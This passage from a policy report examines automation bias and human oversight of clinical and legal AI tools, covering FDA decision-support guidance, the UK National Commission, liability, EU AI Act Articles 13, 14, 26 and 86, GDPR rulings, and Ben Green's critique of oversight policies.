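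Most of the evidence comes from lay people or from physicians reading written cases, and few trials have tested these remedies in working hospitals or law offices. A law firm could ask lawyers to list the precedents they know before they consult an AI, which might help them notice if the AI left one out. But with so few trials, the firm would have to guess whether the benefit was worth the time.

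Remedies for over-reliance are hard to test in practice because AI errors are rare. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a forced pause lowers the acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48%, as in the meal experiment. It would need about 150 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the system is wrong on 2% of cases, that means about 15,000 cases in total, and the hospital would have to establish the right answer in enough of them to find the errors. Detecting a small loss of right answers could also take thousands of cases, so a trial designed only to measure over-reliance might miss the harm the remedy causes.

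## How medical regulators decide which tools need oversight

Most hospitals could not run a trial large enough to show how their doctors respond to AI errors, so before buying software they depend partly on regulators to examine it. Regulators cannot examine every tool, so they must choose which ones to review.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. Companies often need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell a device. In 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, so companies can sell it without that review. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the FDA issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance is not binding, and a company can propose another way to satisfy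 the law.

### The four criteria for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as ECG electrodes.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
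3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. The biopsy system in this report's running example fails the first because it analyses a photograph of the lesion, and the Swedish ECG software would fail because it analyses a heart trace. Exempt software can use a radiologist's written report of a scan, or a single blood glucose result, because clinicians commonly exchange such information. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor, however, count as a pattern, though the FDA acknowledges a continuum between one measurement and many.

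The type of input a tool uses is a crude guide to its risk. A tool that reads a scan and one that reads a written finding from that scan could give the same advice and make the same number of errors, yet only the first would be a device. One justification for this distinction is that a physician can compare a recommendation with a written finding, but cannot easily check how software interpreted thousands of pixels.

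Software for patients and their carers does not meet the third criterion, so the FDA still treats it as a device. The same applies to software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, or that replaces the professional's judgement. The criterion does allow software to offer a list of options, even a ranked one.

### A sepsis alert, a treatment list and a single diagnosis

The table shows how the criteria apply to three tools. The first two are FDA examples, and the third is close to an FDA example.

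| Criterion | Sepsis alert | List of treatments for kidney failure | Language model that gives one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met if it uses single results, but not if it tracks hourly measurements | Met | Met for typed symptoms and test results, but not for a scan or heart trace |
| 2. Medical information | Met if it uses single results | Met | Met for the patient's details, but doubtful if nobody can verify the model's other sources |
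| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Not met, because an alarm is a specific output | Met | Not met, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
| 4. Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met if the physician can see the basis | Depends on the urgency and on what the physician can see |
| Result | Device | Exempt | Device, possibly without enforcement |

Under the current guidance, an alert like the Epic Sepsis Model's is a medical device. This seems sensible, because a doctor with only minutes to respond can do little to check whether the alarm is right.

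The treatment list qualifies because it matches the patient's record to published guidelines, shows how the patient meets the criteria for each treatment, and reports any missing information. The physician has time to read the guidelines and choose a treatment.

The language model is the hardest case. The FDA's closest example is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. If the software shows a single diagnosis because all the alternatives are highly improbable, and it meets the other three criteria, it is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it (a policy called enforcement discretion).

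A model's sources could also be a problem, because the FDA does not extend this leniency to report-writing software that bases a diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that answers from its general training might not qualify, while one that searches and cites clinical guidelines is more likely to. The FDA does not discuss language models in its guidance, and it mentions AI only in a list of methods that a company might disclose. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects missing from the guidance.

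Small changes in a tool's purpose or inputs can end the leniency, as these pairs from the FDA show.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA does intend to enforce them |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
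| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

### What a physician must be able to review

The fourth criterion is the only one that deals directly with over-reliance. To meet it, the FDA recommends that companies disclose four kinds of information in the software or its labelling:

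- The software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- The inputs it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good the data must be.
- A plain-language account of how the company developed and tested the software. This should cover the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely.
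- Relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

Companies should disclose this even if their method is complex or secret. The FDA also advises them to show the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a tool counts as a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool meets the criterion because the physician can open the full studies, read a summary of how strong each one is, and see which ones best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it neither provides the full studies nor shows which ones best match the patient. The criterion does not measure accuracy, so the depression tool might still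 rank treatments more accurately.

A third tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and summarizes the software's performance. This is not enough for the FDA, because the physician cannot see which information from the patient's record the software used, which variables influenced the recommendation most, or whether the company tested the software on separate data.

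The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system", a definition that covers errors of both commission and omission. The FDA argues that urgency increases this bias because users lack time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, whatever the company discloses. It also takes into account how automated the software is.

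Covington notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", and its examples do not make the boundary clear. According to the FDA, software that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital is time-critical, but software that uses blood tests to suggest a hospital patient's daily intravenous fluids can be exempt.

If a physician can check the software's recommendation, the law leaves the checking to the physician; otherwise, the FDA can require evidence about the software before the company sells it. This arrangement is reasonable only if physicians do check the recommendations left to them.

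### What changed from the 2022 guidance

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* dates the FDA's previous full guidance to 28 September 2022. In that version, the FDA considered automation and time pressure under the third criterion, as reasons software might be directing a professional instead of making a recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA moved both to the fourth criterion.

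Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that removing these factors from the third criterion lets software do more without counting as a device. Covington concludes that the approach to time-critical software is unchanged, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the guidance incremental.

Covington's reading is more convincing for urgent tools. Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a sepsis alert that used to fail the third and now fails the fourth is a device either way. Moving urgency from the third criterion to the fourth may make the rule stricter. Enforcement discretion is available to tools that fail the third criterion by giving a single recommendation, but only if they meet the other three. An urgent tool now fails the fourth, so it does not qualify.

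The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January. The National Law Review noticed that the text still linked time-critical software to the third criterion in at least one place, and suggested that this could be an oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction that deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

The larger change is the enforcement discretion for single recommendations. If a company had to offer several options to qualify for the exemption, it might add implausible ones to a correct answer, wasting the physician's time and possibly leading to unnecessary tests. When a patient's symptoms and results point to only one disease, naming just that disease is more honest. The change also spares companies the cost of device review for fairly simple tools, some of which could prevent mistakes that doctors make when working without them.

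The main criticism, made in the National Law Review, is that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA also gives no figure for how improbable the alternatives must be. The software has to determine for each patient whether only one option is appropriate, and it can be wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated system shows a single diagnosis only when it gives that diagnosis a 97% probability. Among 1,000 such patients, about 30 will have another disease, and their physicians will see no alternative on the screen, even though these patients would have benefited most from a list.

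A single answer may also be harder to question. The law school admission experiment provided some inconclusive evidence that explaining every option helps people catch errors. A company could name one diagnosis and still show the evidence against the next most likely one. This would keep most of the benefit of the FDA's change while giving the physician an alternative to compare.

### Whether disclosure leads to independent review

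The fourth criterion can reduce q, the rate at which people accept wrong outputs, only if physicians read the basis for a recommendation and can use it to spot errors. The FDA cites no experiment showing that its recommended disclosures have this effect. Its one reference on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper about time-critical systems.

Two related experiments suggest that a person can have access to the basis for a recommendation without reviewing it well. In the dermatology study, physicians often gave up a right answer when the cited passages seemed to support a wrong one. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw written reasons were less likely to open all the source documents. Neither experiment tested the FDA's full set of disclosures, and the fact-checkers were not clinicians.

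Much of the information the FDA recommends providing also describes the software in general. A physician could read about the training data and clinical studies once and learn that the software is less reliable for some groups of patients. This could help with patients in those groups, but it would not show which of the software's recommendations for other patients are wrong. The information about the individual patient is more promising. For example, if the software reports that a kidney test is missing, the physician can order one before choosing a drug. Case-specific reliability figures also helped people in the income-prediction experiment, except when the figures were misleading.

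A language model's written reasons can also omit what influenced its answer, so a physician who studies them may not be reviewing the real basis for the answer. A company could instead provide guideline passages that let the physician check the diagnosis directly, which would be useful even if the model had reached its answer in some other way. It is unclear whether this would satisfy a law that requires review of "the basis."

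Lack of time is another obstacle to reviewing the basis for recommendations, even when a decision is not urgent. At three minutes each, reviewing the basis for 40 recommendations takes two hours. The FDA's examples assume that the intended user will have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies. A company can describe such a user accurately and still sell the software to a clinic where nobody has two hours to spare. The legal test is what the software is intended to enable, so the software does not become a device just because a physician never opens the studies.

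The phrase "rely primarily" poses a problem, because relying primarily on very accurate software can be the best policy when nobody can recognise its errors. The criterion still makes sense for exempt software. The FDA has not reviewed the accuracy of such software, so a physician may have little reason to rely on it so heavily.

The FDA says companies may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they meet the criterion. A useful test would give clinicians both right and wrong recommendations, with and without the disclosures, and measure how many of each they accept. A company could formally satisfy the FDA's examples without running such a test.

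Disclosure can still help before a hospital buys the software. The purchasing committee has more time than a physician in a clinic, and can compare the patients in the company's studies with the hospital's own. If they differ greatly, the hospital can test the software locally or decide not to buy it. That could reduce the number of wrong outputs physicians see, even if physicians do not review each one carefully.

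### The UK National Commission

In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. Its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), appeared on 10 September 2026. The commission's chair and deputy chair are practising doctors, and more than 12,000 people contributed evidence, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

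The commission found that the public broadly supports AI in healthcare on certain conditions, including "meaningful human oversight" and knowing when doctors use AI in their care. Henrietta Hughes, the deputy chair, said patients want AI that supports clinicians instead of replacing them. Whether oversight is meaningful depends largely on whether the clinician has the time and information to notice an error. A clinician's presence alone is not enough, as the studies of radiologists who followed wrong suggestions showed.

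One of the commission's recommendations could help with this. The MHRA would advise manufacturers during design, development and testing on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use equipment. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, strongly supports this recommendation. If the MHRA's advice includes testing how clinicians respond to wrong outputs, it would address something the FDA leaves mostly to companies.

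The commission also recommends authorising new AI models in stages. A hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and strict limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use, which should help detect a rise in the error rate after a software update or a change in patients. To detect over-reliance as well, hospitals would have to record what clinicians decided when the AI was wrong.

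HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the commission's proposal to give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would state who is responsible for which risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The government would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a product. Health bodies would work together to ensure that patients can obtain redress if AI contributes to substandard care.

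In the UK, manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk category. The commission says that this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use. According to HTN, the MHRA does not regulate some software that only transcribes consultations, summarises them, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can still cause harm if the clinician signs it without noticing. HSSIB has begun investigating the use of such software in hospitals.

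On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations and set out its first steps for each (*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Accepting them does not put them into effect. The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing how to regulate AI devices (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they go on sale.

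### Legal liability for following or rejecting AI advice

In a typical US malpractice case, a patient has to prove that the physician failed to meet the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent physician would have provided, and that this failure caused an injury. An AI error does not prove either point. A physician may have acted reasonably in following a wrong recommendation or in rejecting a correct one.

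In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this standard encourages physicians to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If an AI recommends a better but unusual treatment, a physician who follows the advice risks liability if it goes badly, because the treatment departs from standard care. Giving the usual treatment is legally safer, even though the patient may be worse off. The law could therefore lead physicians to rely too little on AI in the cases where it could help most. The argument would weaken as AI became part of standard care, because a physician could then be negligent for not using it.

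In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors might judge these choices. About 2,000 US adults read about a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it did not protect the physician in the same way. Following unusual AI advice was therefore less risky for the physicians than the 2019 argument implied. But the participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury.

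In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Fear of liability could lead physicians to act on false alarms as well as correct warnings. In the earlier biopsy example, a physician who considered a missed cancer 40 times as bad as a needless biopsy would order a biopsy when the chance of cancer was above about 2.4%. If fear of a lawsuit raised that ratio to 120 whenever the AI had flagged the lesion, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. More patients would then have needless biopsies, mainly to protect the physician.

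*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an American Medical Association (AMA) brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians alone should not be expected to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control. The argument has merit, although the AMA represents physicians and has an interest in limiting their liability.

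Developers have the most control over the software's error rate and can change how it presents its advice. Hospitals choose which products to buy, train staff and decide how many recommendations a physician must review in an hour. Within those limits, physicians control how carefully they examine the patient and consider the advice. If physicians bear all the liability, developers and hospitals have less reason to prevent errors that physicians are unlikely to catch, but if physicians bear none, they have less reason to check the advice.

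The US exemption may make this problem worse. To qualify, software must be intended for physicians who do not rely primarily on its recommendations. If a patient is injured, the developer could cite this intended use and argue that the physician should have found the error. The physician would then be responsible for reviewing the software's recommendations, even though the developer never showed that such a review was feasible.

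In the UK, members of the National AI Commission agreed at their second meeting that uncertainty about liability was a significant barrier to adopting AI. In their final report, they warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against legal claims, welcomed the warning but criticised the lack of specific recommendations to update product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Contracts can divide costs between a hospital and a manufacturer, but a patient who wants to sue the manufacturer may still depend on product liability law. NHS Resolution has published guidance for NHS organisations on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI.

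### A scale from advice to autonomous treatment

Newer systems can draft prescriptions, send messages to patients and carry out a series of tasks. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column applies each level to an invented system for managing blood pressure.

| Level | Name | Example |
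|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the treatment guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription, which a physician must authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within set limits without asking about each change |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over time and adapts its approach |

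Liu and Liu assign a level to each of a product's actions in the setting where a clinic uses it, so one product can have several levels. The blood pressure system might send appointment reminders at A3 but prepare prescriptions at A2. The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it for each patient. By contrast, the FDA's first two criteria depend on the software's inputs, and the IMDRF grid depends on the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides.

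At A2, the software prepares an action that is ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for that case. At A3, it can act without such authorisation at the time, so it is no longer decision support. Liu and Liu propose that each system have a written scope of practice listing what it may do and under what conditions, similar to the limits on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. A separate safety case would set out the remaining risks and the evidence for giving the system that authority. If the necessary conditions no longer hold, the clinic would reduce or suspend the system's authority.

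Liu and Liu proposed the scale in a viewpoint article, and nobody has yet shown that different assessors would assign the same levels or that using it would improve care. They call for independent evaluation of both. They also stress that clinics do not have to move up the scale, and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate.

A2 may be the hardest level to maintain in practice. When software only recommends a higher dose, the physician still has to write the prescription and may notice while doing so that the patient has kidney disease. When the software also prepares the prescription, the physician can accept it with one click, but checking it takes as long as before. A physician who signs without reading has not given informed authorisation, and the system is in effect operating at A3 without the limits and evidence that Liu and Liu would require for that level.

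## Human oversight and the right to an explanation in European law

A physician who must authorise a prescription prepared by software needs to know how reliable the software is and where it tends to fail. The patient may want to know why their dose went up and what part the software played. European law treats these needs separately. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to give professionals the information they need to oversee certain AI systems. The Act and the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitle some people to an explanation of decisions about them.

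Information that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. A table of error rates by patient group would help the physician decide when to doubt the software, but it would not show the patient why their own dose changed.

### Which medical and legal tools are high-risk

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. Under Annex I, AI is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. EU medical device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the biopsy system would be high-risk.

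Annex III instead lists particular uses. One is helping judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission gives software that drafts judgments as an example. Annex III also includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which help decide whom to treat first. It does not list legal research tools for lawyers, so the system that supplied the lawyer's four precedents would not be high-risk, even though a judge might rely on the brief.

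A small difference in purpose can affect whether a system is classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission, a public authority's system that invites people to mammograms is high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care can fall outside that category. A woman overlooked by either system could miss an early diagnosis.

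A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it;
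- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of an exempt task. Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies, but must document their reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Triage scores and reoffending scores use personal data to evaluate individuals, so they would not qualify. A tool that summarises case files for a judge is harder to classify, because its provider could call the task preparatory even though a summary that leaves out an alibi could change the verdict.

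The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing classification guidelines and released its draft guidelines on high-risk classification (2026) for comment in May. In September, it still described them as a draft in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft. US law takes nearly the opposite approach, since a physician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation can help exempt software from device regulation.

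### What the professional must receive

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as the hospital or court that uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply clear instructions |
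| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 13 requires instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks, but it does not require a reason for every output. The instructions could warn a nurse that a triage score is unreliable for certain patients. A general accuracy figure may have little effect on how often people agree with a model. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

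Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias named in any EU law.

Skitka's flight simulation and the trial of AI-trained physicians showed that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. A user's motivation and working conditions can cause automation bias, as can the software's design. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital controls working conditions such as how many patients a nurse must assess in an hour.

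Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring hospitals to give overseers the necessary support. This could include enough time, but the article does not specify that and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The duty would also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove when nobody can establish what the right decision was, as is often the case in court. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias. Such standards could, for instance, have providers test how often users accept planted errors.

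Article 14 requires a specific human check only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check helps less if both people mistake a close resemblance for a match. The Act does not require a second person to check a triage score or a draft judgment.

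### Postponed duties and missing standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others were still in development.

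The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged system without ever having to meet these rules.

The rules for medical AI may also change before they apply. MedTech Europe, the trade body that published *AI Act deal lands* (2026), wanted manufacturers to follow device law alone. Legislators kept medical devices under the Act, but told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duplicate requirements. The duplicates could include parts of Articles 13 and 14. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as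 high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

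An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice made a version of this tactic harder in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the applicant did not get the loan. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal how it weighted the applicant's data.

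The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have said that it had not refused the loan.

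When Article 22 covers a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

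The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation to be faithful as well as plausible. A statement such as "with no missed payments, you would have passed" meets this requirement if the company has run the system on the changed data. A SHAP chart or a language model's written reasons might not meet it.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. By contrast, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted that the defendant could not find out how his risk score weighted each input. Even in Europe, the GDPR would not have covered that sentencing decision, because criminal justice has its own data protection directive.

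### Article 86 of the AI Act

Most decision support leaves a real choice to a professional, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often do not apply. In some of these cases, Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

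AlgoSoc argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But the argument may understate the right's importance, because Article 86, unlike the GDPR, does not require the decision to be solely automated.

A bigger limitation is that Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III. The biopsy system is high-risk under Annex I, so a patient whose physician relied on it would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. National medical law may still require the physician to explain the decision.

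It is also unclear when people can start using the Article 86 right to an explanation. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) says that dates the Omnibus did not address are unchanged. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems yet. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system has been used on them also starts in December 2027, and people who do not know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

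### A hospital triage score

Suppose a man with diabetes arrives at an emergency department with mild chest discomfort. Software gives him a low urgency score, and the nurse could change his place in the queue but doesn't. He waits three hours and turns out to be having a heart attack.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 concern what the nurse needed before making that decision. The provider's instructions might warn that the score underestimates urgency in people with diabetes, who can have heart attacks with little pain. The hospital would have to make sure the nurse was competent to use this warning and had the authority to move the patient up the queue.

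The patient's rights depend on how the nurse used the score.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The score effectively decides his place in the queue | The nurse decides on the basis of the score |
| What he can learn | How the system used his data to reach the result | What role the score played and the main elements of the decision |
| Possible explanation | "With a heart rate above 120, you would have been in the urgent group" | "The nurse saw the low score, found your pulse and blood pressure normal, and did not change your place" |

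SCHUFA would help the patient argue that the score was the real decision, but that case involved a score from one company and a contract with another. A court would have to extend the reasoning to a hospital that produces the score itself and uses it to set the order of a queue.

The court would also have to decide whether nurses draw strongly on the score. Frequent agreement with the score would not prove that they do, but if they nearly always follow it when their own assessment differs, the score effectively determines the outcome.

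If Article 22 applied, the hospital would need a legal basis for using the score this way. It could hardly rely on explicit consent from people in pain who need urgent care, so it would probably need a law that permits this use and includes suitable safeguards.

The patient could learn exactly why he waited, but neither explanation in the table would include the warning that the score is unreliable for people with diabetes. That warning is in the instructions to the hospital, and it is the fact that would best support a complaint.

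### The argument from human oversight

The case for allowing a high-risk system because a person oversees it has four premises:

1. The overseer can detect the system's errors.
2. The overseer has enough time to look for them.
3. The overseer has the authority to override the system.
4. The overseer has good reason to override wrong outputs and accept right ones.

If all four are true, oversight should make the system safer. Whether it becomes acceptable also depends on how much harm the remaining errors do.

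The first premise does not require the overseer to catch every error. Formulas from Schoeffer and colleagues imply that, in yes-or-no decisions,

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

where both kinds of override are shares of all decisions. Suppose software sorts 1,000 patients into urgent and non-urgent and gets 50 wrong. A nurse who overrides it 60 times and is right 20 times reduces its errors by 20 but adds 40, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. The nurse could still reduce harm if the 20 corrected patients were in danger and the other 40 only moved ahead of someone who could safely wait. Experiments with clinicians suggest that overseers often miss errors, so a hospital should test this premise for its own system.

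The second premise depends largely on staffing. Article 14 requires the third premise in principle, since overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output. But nurses have less authority in practice than they have formally if they must justify every override to a manager and never have to justify agreement.

The Act does least about the fourth premise. An overseer who wrongly rejects the software's advice may take all the blame, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. Patients and defendants also bear most of the loss when an overseer accepts the software's errors. Buijsman cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often harming third parties.

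### Green's objection and the replies

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame for a system they could not realistically correct.

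The AI Act requires more than human oversight. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy, and Article 14 describes oversight as especially relevant to the risks that remain despite these requirements. The law therefore does not treat a human check as sufficient, but organisations may still do so in practice. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

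Another reply is that imperfect overseers can still be useful. A nurse who catches 15 of the software's 50 errors and adds 5 new ones reduces the total from 50 to 40, and removing the nurse would not make the software any better. Green's objection still applies, because it concerns whether overseers justify using a system that would otherwise be unacceptable, and 40 errors may still be too many.

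Green proposed that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that using it is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Article 27 of the AI Act partly meets this proposal by requiring public bodies and some others to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, and describe their oversight measures, before first using it. It does not require experimental evidence that those measures work, or public approval.

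The European Parliament had earlier recognised part of the problem. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it said that having a human correct the system "is not feasible in all cases", and referred to experiments on the subject. The Act's final text contains no such warning.

Green's proposal could delay systems that would help people. Triage nurses make mistakes without software too, and patients may get worse service while a hospital spends two years on trials and public review. A small test with planted errors would be much faster, and could at least show whether nurses notice when an urgent patient has a low score.

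### Explanations owed for their own sake

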